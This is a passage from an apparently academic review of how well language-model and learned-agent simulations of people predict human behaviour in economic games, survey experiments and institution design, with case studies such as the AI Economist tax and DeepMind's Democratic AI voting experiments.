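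The reply is more convincing for rules that players can respond to as soon as they read them. Teo compared a game of exactly ten rounds with one that had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Theory predicts more cooperation when the end is uncertain, and the largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 coins more in that case. Smaller models showed no difference, and the comparison has no matching human trial. The doubts about learning remain for rules that need time to work, including redistribution rules optimized by machine learning.

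### When agents choose their own institution

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment in which people moved to the sanctioning group. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose the group with sanctions or the one without, then decided how much to give to its pot. In the sanctioning group, an agent could pay 1 coin to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. The prompts did not tell agents what to aim for.

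The first four models in the table answer without long reasoning. The other five are early reasoning models from OpenAI, and o3-mini appears at three levels of effort. The share of humans choosing sanctions comes from the end of the experiment, while the models' shares cover all rounds.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions (%) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9 | 1.66 |
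| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100.0 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model gave less than any of the other models, and three of the five reasoning models chose sanctions less than half the time. o1-mini's explanations often included the argument that giving nothing maximizes one's own payoff when nobody can punish. The term "free riders" describes only some of the reasoning models. Contributions of 5 coins or fewer made up 69% of o1-mini's choices and 51% of o1-preview's, but only 7% of o3-mini's at low effort and none at medium effort. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single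 run.

That run also shows that sanctions can backfire. Each agent would have earned 40 coins per round, including the 20 provided for sanctioning, if everyone had kept all their coins and nobody had used sanctions. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed 12.6 coins on average but punished each other so much that they earned only 37.

The study mainly compares levels of cooperation. Because the agents chose their own group, any difference in contributions between the groups could come from the sanctions or from the kind of agent that joins. The share choosing each group is better evidence of how the rules rank, and on this measure Llama-3.3-70B looks very human. But people had to learn to prefer sanctions, while Llama's agents chose them in about 523 of 525 decisions, so nearly all of them must have done so from the first round. Llama's agents also sustained cooperation almost entirely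 with rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. A designer who used these agents to decide whether an institution needs fines or bonuses would probably choose bonuses, and the human results don't support that choice.

Rules can also give one person the power to punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of five agents that had no manager with groups that had a fixed, elected or rotating one. The manager sees what each agent contributed and can punish or reward agents. With no manager, xAI's Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of its decisions and Alibaba's Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, Grok contributed in 100% of its decisions and Qwen in between 56% and 76%. Across models, a fixed manager did best, followed by an elected one and then a rotating one.

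This experiment compares rules directly, but it has no human benchmark, and the benefit of a manager is doubtful even for the agents. Groups with a manager could also exchange messages, while groups without one could not. In another of the study's experiments, messages alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so most of the improvement may come from talking. The figures are also unstable. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one set of groups with no manager and no messages, but only 55.5% of the time in another. The study also counts any positive contribution as cooperation, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% without a manager while giving only half its coins.

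### Whether the agents recognize the game

The public goods game is so well known that a model may recognize it from the prompt. SILICA has two controls that help show whether a model is responding to the rules rather than to the wording or a remembered result.

One control presents the same rules in a different form, for example by listing the two actions in the opposite order or describing an agent's character in a table instead of a sentence. These changes should make no difference, and they had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons. But some effects were very large. Swapping the order of the actions in the prisoner's dilemma cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and putting the character description in a table raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions in the public goods game by about 4 coins.

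The other control changes the payoffs so that the behavior published for human players is no longer the most profitable. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always earns more points, whatever the other player does. In the ordinary game, people defect more in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds of the altered game but defected in 32% of the last rounds, although defecting could only lower its score. It seems to have followed the pattern of the original game.

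Bin Tareaf made a similar change to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but here the responder gets 40 points for rejecting and so should refuse any smaller offer. Only one of the twelve models reliably did so, and it was the only one trained to reason. Bin Tareaf describes altered payoffs for the four other kinds of game, but not for the public goods game. A comparable public goods game could return more than 1 coin to the giver for each coin given, so that keeping coins would be a mistake.

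Models very commonly recognize the purpose of a study. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviewed 576 simulations from 350 papers and tested whether six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, could infer that purpose from the available prompts. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases overall and in about 91% of cases for public goods and shared-resource studies. Only about 30% of the studies in that group checked their results against human data.

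Recognizing an experiment could make agents look more prosocial than people. *The PIMMUR Principles* argues that a model that knows it is in an experiment may behave in ways it expects others to approve of, much as people overstate their generosity in surveys. Similarly, a model simulating a published survey study may already know the result. Approval-seeking would fit the high and rising contributions in SILICA, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of the five experiments that the review repeated was a public goods game, and the new versions changed more than how easy the experiment was to recognize. For example, agents in a conformity study followed the majority less often in the new version, but they also learned the others' opinions through conversation instead of from a list.

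In SILICA, Bin Tareaf asked the models, outside the games, whether they could name each experiment. Their answers predicted none of their behaviour, which is evidence against a simple link between recognition and generosity. The agents are not simply acting out the textbook result either, because their contributions would then decline without punishment and rise with it. Training as an assistant may matter more. It had the largest effect on first-round contributions of all the settings Teo varied, and models with this training gave more than base models. If it is the main cause of the agents' generosity, disguising the game would not make them much less generous.

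## Realistic answers are not the same as correct effects

Most of the models in SILICA contributed about as much as people did in the first round of the public goods game, but adding punishment often lowered their contributions. Survey and psychology experiments let researchers compare these two kinds of accuracy, realistic answers and correct effects, on a much larger scale.

Suppose people's support for a carbon tax averages 50 out of 100, and a leaflet raises it to 54. The 4-point rise is a treatment effect, the change in an outcome that an intervention causes. One simulator gives an average of 52 both with and without the leaflet. Both figures are within 2 points of the truth, so the simulator does well on what researchers call statistical realism, the resemblance between simulated and human answers. But it misses the treatment effect, and a campaign that relied on it would drop the leaflet.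 A simulator that gave 70 without the leaflet and 74 with it would be 20 points too high each time, but it would get the effect exactly right because the errors cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

A simulator can score well on realism and still get effects wrong, because people differ from each other far more than an intervention such as a leaflet changes any of them. For example, someone's age, country and politics predict their opinion of a carbon tax better than whether they read a leaflet about it.

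### A test in 62 countries

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated people. They used an existing climate change experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experiment randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation. It then measured their belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, defined as the number of trees (up to eight) they earned in a voluntary work task. Li and Ji put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

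Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, answered as each participant. The prompt gave the person's age, country, education, possessions and politics, and the text of any intervention the person had received.

The models' answers missed the real ones by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average. Two simple regressions, which predict an answer from a weighted sum of the same facts, did about as well, with errors of 23.0 and 23.7 points. But the models missed the treatment effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' errors of 4.3 to 4.4.

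The regressions had an advantage, however, because Li and Ji fitted a separate one for each intervention, using the answers of people who had received it. The regressions therefore estimated effects from human results, while the models had to forecast the effects. A regression of this kind couldn't predict the effect of a new intervention with no human data. The comparison shows that two methods with similar realism can differ greatly on effects, but it doesn't show that the models forecast badly given the information available to them.

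A second result is more useful to a designer choosing a prompt. Before a trial, the only human data usually come from people under the present rules, so a designer would naturally choose the prompt that best reproduces their answers. Li and Ji copied this situation by comparing prompts on 5,093 people from the control group. A prompt that included the real answers of six similar people produced the most realistic answers. In the full test, this prompt again had the lowest error on individual answers for all three models, but it increased the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For action, Claude's error on effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The error rose even though the six examples came from people in the same condition, so a prompt for someone who had read about the consensus included answers from others who had read about it.

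Another prompt told the model to work out the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. It reduced the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. Its results on realism were mixed, so a designer who chose by realism would have rejected the prompt that was more accurate on effects.

Realism also poorly predicted which countries' effects the models would get right. The rank correlation between error in the models' answers and error in their effects was only 0.10. Noise in the human results may explain part of this, since each of the 62 countries had only about 80 people on average in each of the 12 groups. Two more climate experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, showed no consistent relationship either.

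The models predicted actions less accurately than attitudes. They missed individual actions by 41 to 43 points, compared with 15 to 18 for belief and policy support, and their largest errors on effects were also for action. One reason is that the simulated people's actions matched their beliefs more closely than real people's did. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among the participants. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated people, it was 0.39 with the plain prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values, even though that prompt gave the most accurate effects overall.

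Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to argue against climate action. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action followed no clear pattern. This is a reason to be cautious about pretests, because an institution's results depend on what participants do.

### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report a much more favourable result in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, had GPT-4 simulate the participants, and compared the simulated groups to predict each effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, which was at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

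The version published in 2026 covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for experiments that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization cannot explain it. But the predicted effects were systematically too large. The correlation was also lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are closer to a designer's problem because they test many interventions against each other.

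Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still have large errors, because correlation ignores scale. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the human effects, but their mean squared error was only 10% lower than that of predicting zero every time. When Shao and colleagues scaled the predictions down, using human results from the other experiments, the error was 66% lower than that of predicting zero. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained useful information about which effects were larger, but greatly overstated their size.

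### A simulation that always predicts no effect

Researchers often validate a simulation by testing whether its effect is close enough to the human one. They first choose a margin δ, the largest error they would accept. If E is the simulated effect minus the human effect, the simulation passes when

|E| + 1.645 × SE(E) < δ,

where SE(E) is the standard error of E. The second term allows for chance, so that a simulation whose true error is as large as the margin passes at most 5% of the time.

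Shao and colleagues apply this test to what they call the zero reference, a "simulation" that always predicts no effect. Its error is simply the human effect b with the sign reversed, so it passes when

|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ,

where SE is the standard error of the human effect. Suppose an intervention changes an outcome by 0.05 standard deviations (SD), with a standard error of 0.06. The left side is 0.05 + 0.099 = 0.149, so with a margin of 0.20 the zero reference passes. Any simulation that also passes has done no better than a rule that ignores the intervention. Anyone can make this calculation before running a simulation, because it uses only the human results.

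The table shows how GPT-4 and the zero reference did on the 156 comparisons with a margin of 0.20 SD.

| | Zero reference passes | Zero reference fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| GPT-4 fails | 30 | 68 | 98 |
| Total | 72 | 84 | 156 |

The zero reference, which always predicts no effect, passed 72 times, while GPT-4 passed 58 times. The zero reference also passed on 42 of those 58 comparisons, so the evidence that GPT-4 responds to the interventions comes from the other 16. On the comparisons where the zero reference failed, a model that ignored the interventions but had the same random noise in its predictions would pass only 1.58 times on average. Shao and colleagues chose the margin after the data were public, but GPT-4 stayed well ahead of such a model in every variation they tried.

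Counting how often simulated and human results agree on statistical significance has the same weakness. GPT-4's predictions matched the human results on 91 or 110 of the 156 comparisons, depending on how one calculates the uncertainty of the predictions. Predicting "not significant" every time would have matched on 93.

Shao and colleagues found the same problem with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a preregistered test. They had it simulate two experiments in which people learned how many others support action on climate change. With a margin of 0.10 SD, the model passed three of four tests on people's intentions. But the message had barely changed human intentions (by 0.007 and 0.031 SD on average), so the zero reference passed all four. In one experiment, two smaller models passed even though their simulated effect was in the wrong direction.

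The message did change people's beliefs about others in that experiment, by 0.351 SD. It changed the beliefs of Sonnet's simulated people by only 0.065 SD, about a fifth as much. So language models do not always exaggerate effects, and a designer can't correct every simulation by shrinking its predictions.

For a designer, b is the difference between two designs in human trials, and the zero reference is a simulation that shows no difference between them. This simulation passes whenever the designs perform about equally well with people. Choosing the worse design then does little harm, but the pass is not evidence that the simulation would detect a much better design.

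The test is also stricter than some decisions require. A simulated effect beats the zero reference only if it is closer to the human effect than zero is, so any effect more than twice the human size fails. The Facebook simulation correctly identified the more effective message, but it would fail badly because its effect was ten times too large. A designer who needs only the ranking of designs should test the ranking directly, preferably on designs whose results differed widely in experiments with people.

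### How large a human benchmark must be

Even a perfect simulation can fail if the human experiment is too small. More simulated participants reduce the simulation's share of SE(E), but the human share remains. The margin must therefore exceed 1.645 × SE, which Shao and colleagues call the precision floor. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error is about √(2/n) SD, so the experiment needs more than

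2 × (1.645/δ)²

people per group. That is about 136 for a margin of 0.20 SD and about 540 for a margin of 0.10. These are minimums, since a simulation that only just clears the floor must match the human estimate exactly. In the survey archive, 63% of the comparisons were too imprecise for any simulation to pass at 0.10. With Li and Ji's 80 people per group in each country, the floor is 0.26 SD.

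When participants interact, the sample size is the number of groups, not the number of people. Shao and colleagues show how much this matters in one of the few tests of a design for a group process. Their human experiment gave five-person groups a hidden-profile task, in which each member knows different facts and the best option becomes clear only when they share them. A language model facilitated 70 of the groups, and another 70 had no facilitator. Groups with a facilitator brought up, on average, 2.9 more of the 30 facts (standard error 0.81).

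Even with 350 people in each condition, the precision floor is 1.645 × 0.81 = 1.33 facts, almost half the effect of 2.9 facts. The zero reference passes at any margin above 2.9 + 1.33 = 4.23 facts.

In the simulation, one model played all five members, while GPT-4o acted as facilitator and counted the facts. The table shows the facilitator's effect for three models.

| | Groups without / with facilitator | Effect (facts) | Difference from people (95% interval) |
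|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 / 70 | +2.9 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 / 39 | +1.02 | −1.88 (−3.55 to −0.21) |
| Qwen | 70 / 70 | +1.39 | −1.51 (−3.36 to +0.33) |
| Mistral | 70 / 70 | −1.79 | −4.69 (−6.48 to −2.90) |

A designer who used Sonnet or Qwen would correctly choose the facilitator, and one who used Mistral would reject it. The size of the facilitator's effect is much less certain. Sonnet passes and the zero reference fails only when the margin is between 3.28 and 4.23 facts. Those margins are wider than the human effect, so passing is weak evidence that Sonnet gets the size right.

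Sonnet could not have matched the human effect. Its groups brought up 27.24 of the 30 facts without a facilitator, so a facilitator could add at most 2.76. Facilitators help when people don't share what they know, and Sonnet's agents almost always shared it. In the same way, the benefit of punishment did not show up when agents were already generous.

The way facts were counted adds more doubt, especially about the Mistral result. In a pilot, GPT-4o's labels agreed with another model's for only 61.7% of messages. The plan had required 85%, but Shao and colleagues kept GPT-4o's labels. A human coder later checked 15 groups, and the coder's counts almost matched GPT-4o's on average. But in the five Mistral groups, GPT-4o counted too many facts without a facilitator and too few with one, which biased the facilitator's effect downwards by 1.17 facts. If all the Mistral groups had the same bias,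 the effect for Mistral would be about −0.6 instead of −1.79. Five groups are too few to establish that, but the check shows that a pretest should look for labelling errors in each design separately.

### Studies that models recognize but do not reproduce

Sonnet named one of the two climate experiments correctly in all 20 attempts, yet it greatly underestimated how much the message changed beliefs. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap between recognizing a study and reproducing its results. It rebuilds 12 classic studies of judgment, strategic games and social psychology, and runs the original statistical tests on simulated participants' answers. It tests ten models with four levels of detail about the participant, from none to a full life story. Each result gets an agreement score from 0 to 1, the probability that the human and simulated data support the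 same conclusion.

To measure recognition, the researchers showed two models materials from two studies and asked which studies the materials came from. The first study found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. DeepSeek V3.2 identified it every time and GPT-OSS-120b 5% of the time, but both reproduced the result almost perfectly. The second was the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. DeepSeek identified it 95% of the time and GPT-OSS 65%, but their agreement scores were only 0.29 and 0.35, respectively.

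So a model can have learned about a study and still fail to behave like its participants, and it can reproduce a result without naming the source. The evidence covers only two models and two studies, so it shows that this can happen more than that it generally does. Rewording the materials or removing names from them changed scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. But unlike SILICA's altered payoffs, these changes left the original answers correct, so a model that had learned the typical behavior could still reproduce it.

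*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used a revised version of the benchmark and found that half of the simulated results showed either no effect or the opposite of the human effect. For example, people prefer a sure option when a choice is worded as a gain and a gamble when the same choice is worded as a loss, but the agents often chose the sure option both times. Where the direction was right and the sizes could be compared, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size.

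The simulations agreed least with human results in strategic games, the closest of the three areas to an institution. Averaged over all models and descriptions, the revised agreement scores are 0.35 for games, 0.50 for individual judgment and 0.53 for social psychology. The simulations were also poor at showing which effects are large. In the first version of the benchmark, the correlation between simulated and human effect sizes never exceeded 0.31, while a perfect replication with new participants would reach about 0.93.

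This is far below GPT-4's 0.81 on the survey archive, but the models and the experiments both differ. The archive's survey experiments mostly have people read something and give an opinion, while the benchmark mixes bargaining, number guessing and judgments of probability. A designer should therefore be cautious about applying the survey result to a game.

### More detail about each person

One way to make simulated people less alike is to base each one on a real person, creating what researchers call a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. Each twin's prompt included all of that person's answers. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

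The table compares the twins with simpler versions. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do too.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
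| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the twins hundreds of a person's own answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over giving them no information about that person, and the gain over giving them 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. Their accuracy was 75%, but random answers score 63%. The twins' average answer was typically 0.35 SD from the human average, about the error expected from asking ten people.

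In an earlier test cited by Peng and colleagues, twins built from the same data were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, but they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects.

Peng and colleagues identify five distortions: twins differ too little from each other, rely on stereotypes, represent some groups better than others, have ideological biases, and are more rational than people. When a pretest compares two rules, a political bias that shifts every answer by the same amount cancels out, but excess rationality doesn't if one rule is easier to understand than the other.

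### From single readers to groups

In Li and Ji's data and most of the survey archive, each person reads something and responds alone. Some choices about institutions are similar, such as which explanation of the rules gets more people to register for an auction, or which notice persuades more sellers to join a market. GPT-4's record on survey experiments is some evidence that simulations can help screen such texts, but the evidence is weaker when the outcome is an action rather than an opinion.

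The evidence is weaker when several rules work together. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Institutions have many such interactions. In the human market for repairs, for example, verifiability significantly helped only when sellers competed. A simulation that missed this interaction would lead designers to recommend verifiability for markets where it helps little.

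Participants in an institution also respond to each other, so small errors can grow. Suppose real players in a public goods game start by giving 10 coins each, then give 90% of the previous round's average under the present rules and 100% under a new rule. Simulated players also start at 10 coins but give 97% under both. In the second round, real players give 9 coins under the present rules and 10 under the new one, while simulated players give 9.7, an error of less than one coin in each case. By the tenth round, real players give 3.9 coins under the present rules and 10 under the new one, while simulated players give 7.6 under both. The simulated players would look very realistic in a check of single responses, but the simulation would show no benefit from the new rule.

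Interaction can also make errors disappear, as it did in Gode and Sunder's double auction with random traders, so the designer has to compare results for the institution as a whole.

Such comparisons need many groups. For a margin of 0.20 SD, the minimum of 136 groups per design requires 680 people per design in groups of five, or 2,720 in markets of twenty traders, and few laboratories could pay for that. But changes to an institution often have much larger effects than a leaflet does. If two designs differ by two between-group standard deviations, six groups per design are usually enough to show which one people do better under. Pairs of existing designs whose results with people differ this much are the cheapest way to test whether a simulation reproduces the difference.

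## Picking the winner: how selection exploits a simulator's errors

A simulated session costs a few cents, so designers will rarely compare only two designs. They can score twenty versions of an auction, or let a program search through thousands, and take the highest-scoring one to the human trial. But the more designs they compare, the more the simulator's errors contribute to the winner's score.

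### The best of twenty

Suppose 20 designs would all score exactly 50 with people, and a simulator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The designer picks the design with the highest simulated score, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. The largest of 20 such errors is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore appears about 1.87 × 5 = 9.3 points better than it is, even though the simulator is unbiased.

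| Designs compared | Average overrating of the winner (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 |

Errors that the designs share don't help any one of them win. A correlation of 0.8 between the designs' errors cuts the winner's false lead over the average design from 9.3 points to 4.2. Running new sessions can expose a winner that got lucky draws, but not one that won because simulated bidders misunderstand its rules.

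When all the designs are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the designer picks, but the forecast is still wrong, and the designer may pay for new software for a gain that never comes. When the designs differ, picking the top one still helps. Suppose their true scores also have a standard deviation of 5. On average, the winner then leads the average design by 13.2 points in simulation and by 6.6 with people. The best design leads by 9.3 with people, so the average regret, the amount lost by not choosing the best design, is 2.7 points. If the designer instead tries the top three designs on people and picks the best of them, and the human trials are exact, the lead with people rises to about 8.5. A designer with money for three trials is therefore better off testing three finalists than using all three trials to confirm one.

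### When the search finds the flaw

In this calculation, designs benefit from the simulator's errors only by luck. A search program can make the problem worse, because it keeps changing a design in whatever direction raises the simulated score. If the simulator greatly overrates some designs that the search can reach, the search will tend to move towards them.

Suppose a program searches for the auction with the highest revenue and can charge the winner any multiple k of their bid. Its simulated bidders offer 85% of their value whatever the payment rule, which is roughly how GPT-4o bids. Revenue then rises in proportion to k. The winner pays 85% of their value when k is 1 and 102% when k is 1.2, so the program keeps raising k. Bidders who understood the rule would care only about the payment, k times the bid, so they would divide their bids by k and revenue would be the same for every k.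 The program's entire gain comes from the simulated bidders' failure to make this adjustment. A price above the winner's value is easy to notice, but the same kind of mistake is much harder to spot in an institution with dozens of adjustable rules.

Researchers have measured this in robotics. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine programs that steer a small wheeled robot to a given point in a room it has not seen before. They had trained the programs in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors that was used for a navigation competition in 2019. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program through trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

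The researchers set up a laboratory room in three layouts with cardboard obstacles and scanned each layout in 3D to make a simulated copy. In each layout, every program attempted each of five trips three times in the real room and three times in the copy. That made 810 runs in total, and the runs in the real room took about 40 hours.

A trip counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulated scores put 9 of the 36 pairs of programs in the wrong order.

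Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so a robot that slid around a corner got credit for a shortcut through the wall. One program, which estimated distances from ordinary camera images, had a path score of 0.80 in the simulated room but 0.58 in the real one. With sliding turned off, its simulated score fell to 0.44.

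Training seems to have adapted some of the programs to this fault. In a larger set of scanned buildings, turning sliding off cut path scores by an average of 0.27 for the three programs that had trained with sliding on, compared with 0.17 for the six that had trained with it off. Sliding may not explain all of this difference, because those three had also trained without any randomness in the robot's movements.

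Kadian and colleagues then retuned the simulator. They tried 22 settings, combining sliding on or off with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting had no sliding and no random error. It raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the path score, and reduced wrongly ordered pairs from nine to five.

Selection can also make a simulator look more accurate than it is. The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine programs on which they report the result. Turning off sliding is justified apart from the correlations, since real robots stop at walls. Removing the random error has no such justification, because real motors are imprecise, though the researchers suspect they modeled that imprecision incorrectly.

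Choosing by path score in the faulty simulator would still have picked the right program. The program with the best real score, 0.74, also came first in simulation before and after the retuning. But it led by only 0.81 to 0.80 with sliding on, and by 0.70 to 0.64 with sliding off.

### A tax designed on simulated workers

A few research teams have optimized an institution on simulated people and then tried it on real ones. The best-known projects simulated people with either programs trained by reinforcement learning to maximize their own rewards or neural networks fitted to records of human play, rather than with language models.

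In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) designed an income tax for a small simulated economy. Four workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some workers are more skilled and earn more for each house. A program called the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

The workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning. Each worker tries to increase its income after tax, minus a cost for effort. The planner tries to increase equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the workers' total income, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same amount. Heavy taxes raise equality but discourage work.

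The main baseline was a tax based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which derives rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxation. In simulation, the learned tax scored 16% higher than the Saez tax on equality multiplied by productivity.

The researchers then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under four systems in random order: no tax, a version of the US federal income tax, the Saez tax and the learned tax. Participants earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their results. One batch had 58 participants and 57 games, and another had 57 participants and 68 games. To remove lost connections and idle players, the researchers dropped games that produced fewer than 1,000 coins, which left 51 and 60 games respectively. This filter could make a tax that sometimes discourages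 people from working look better than it is, because it removes that tax's worst games.

In the first batch, the learned tax did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, and its only statistically significant lead was over the system with no tax. In the second batch, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with fewer coins.

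The game that people played was simpler than the simulated one. It had no trading, because the researchers could not make a usable trading screen. Moving and gathering took no effort, and building took 50% more effort than in the simulation. The game also showed players how many more houses were worth building. Because people earned much less than the simulated workers, the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three.

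People also blocked each other's way to the wood and stone, and sometimes trapped each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of trading, since workers who can sell to each other have less to gain from blocking each other.

The learned tax had a 16% lead in simulation, where the planner could set new rates in each of the ten tax periods. The people instead faced one fixed schedule, chosen from several that the training had produced. Even with simulated workers, this schedule was only about as good as the Saez tax, so its similar result with people may be roughly what the simulation predicted. Productivity also varied a lot, and the first batch had only about 13 usable games per tax, so a real difference of several percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

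The simulated lead was smaller in later versions of the work. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) put it at 12% for equality times productivity and 8% for weighted welfare. In the journal version, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) report the same leads for four workers, but only 8.6% and 2% for ten. Comparison with a better-performing Saez tax may explain part of the fall from 16%. The Saez formula depends on how strongly incomes respond to tax, and the journal version uses the value that made the Saez tax perform best, about 3, instead of the 0.87 that an ordinary estimate gave. The journal version's main results come only from simulated workers, and the researchers state that these results are not ready for use as policy.

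*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by AI Economist designer David Parkes, makes a different criticism. It points out that the original study's tax took more than half of each extra coin at every income level, and up to 80% at low incomes. Simulated workers will accept any tax that leaves them a reason to work, but voters would probably reject this one.

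### A redistribution rule that people voted for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used people's votes to judge how good a rule was. They used a public goods game in which the pot again grows by 60% but need not be shared equally. Each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, which is 10 or fewer. Returning each player's own contribution plus 60% removes the reward for free riding, but leaves the poorer players poor.

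The researchers, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, first recorded about 4,000 people playing under various rules in pilot experiments. They then trained neural networks to predict a player's next contribution from the game so far, and used these networks as virtual players. Each virtual player voted for the rule that paid it more relative to its starting coins, because this relative payoff had best predicted real votes in the pilots. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the virtual players' votes.

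New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted between the two. The vote set the chance of each rule applying in a final paid stage, so participants had a reason to vote honestly. The table gives the learned rule's share of the vote against each rival.

| Rival rule | How it divides the pot | Vote for the learned rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 66.2 |
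| Libertarian | Each player's own contribution plus 60% | 60.8 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins that players contribute | 54.5 |

The virtual players had also identified the liberal egalitarian rule as the strongest rival. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, people showed no reliable preference between it and the learned rule. The two rules are similar, but the learned rule pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. The learned rule also won 62.4% of the vote against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

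These votes show that the learned rule was more popular, but not whether it won by as much as it had with the virtual players. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison, using a game about a shared resource that can run out. A planner divides a pool of up to 200 units among four players. Each player decides how much to keep and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. The pool lasts if players return at least 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they receive, but each player earns more in the short run by keeping everything.

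The researchers recorded 537 games and again trained virtual players to imitate people. This time the planner's goal was to increase the total that players kept over 40 rounds. In the first experiment, 160 groups of four played under the learned rule or one of three simple rules. The simple rules gave everyone equal amounts, gave amounts in proportion to what each player had last returned, or mixed the two. Players kept about 150% more under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the three, and the total was divided more equally. Simulations with the virtual players had closely predicted the results under all four rules.

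The proportional rule did badly because a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in every later round. The learned rule also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full.

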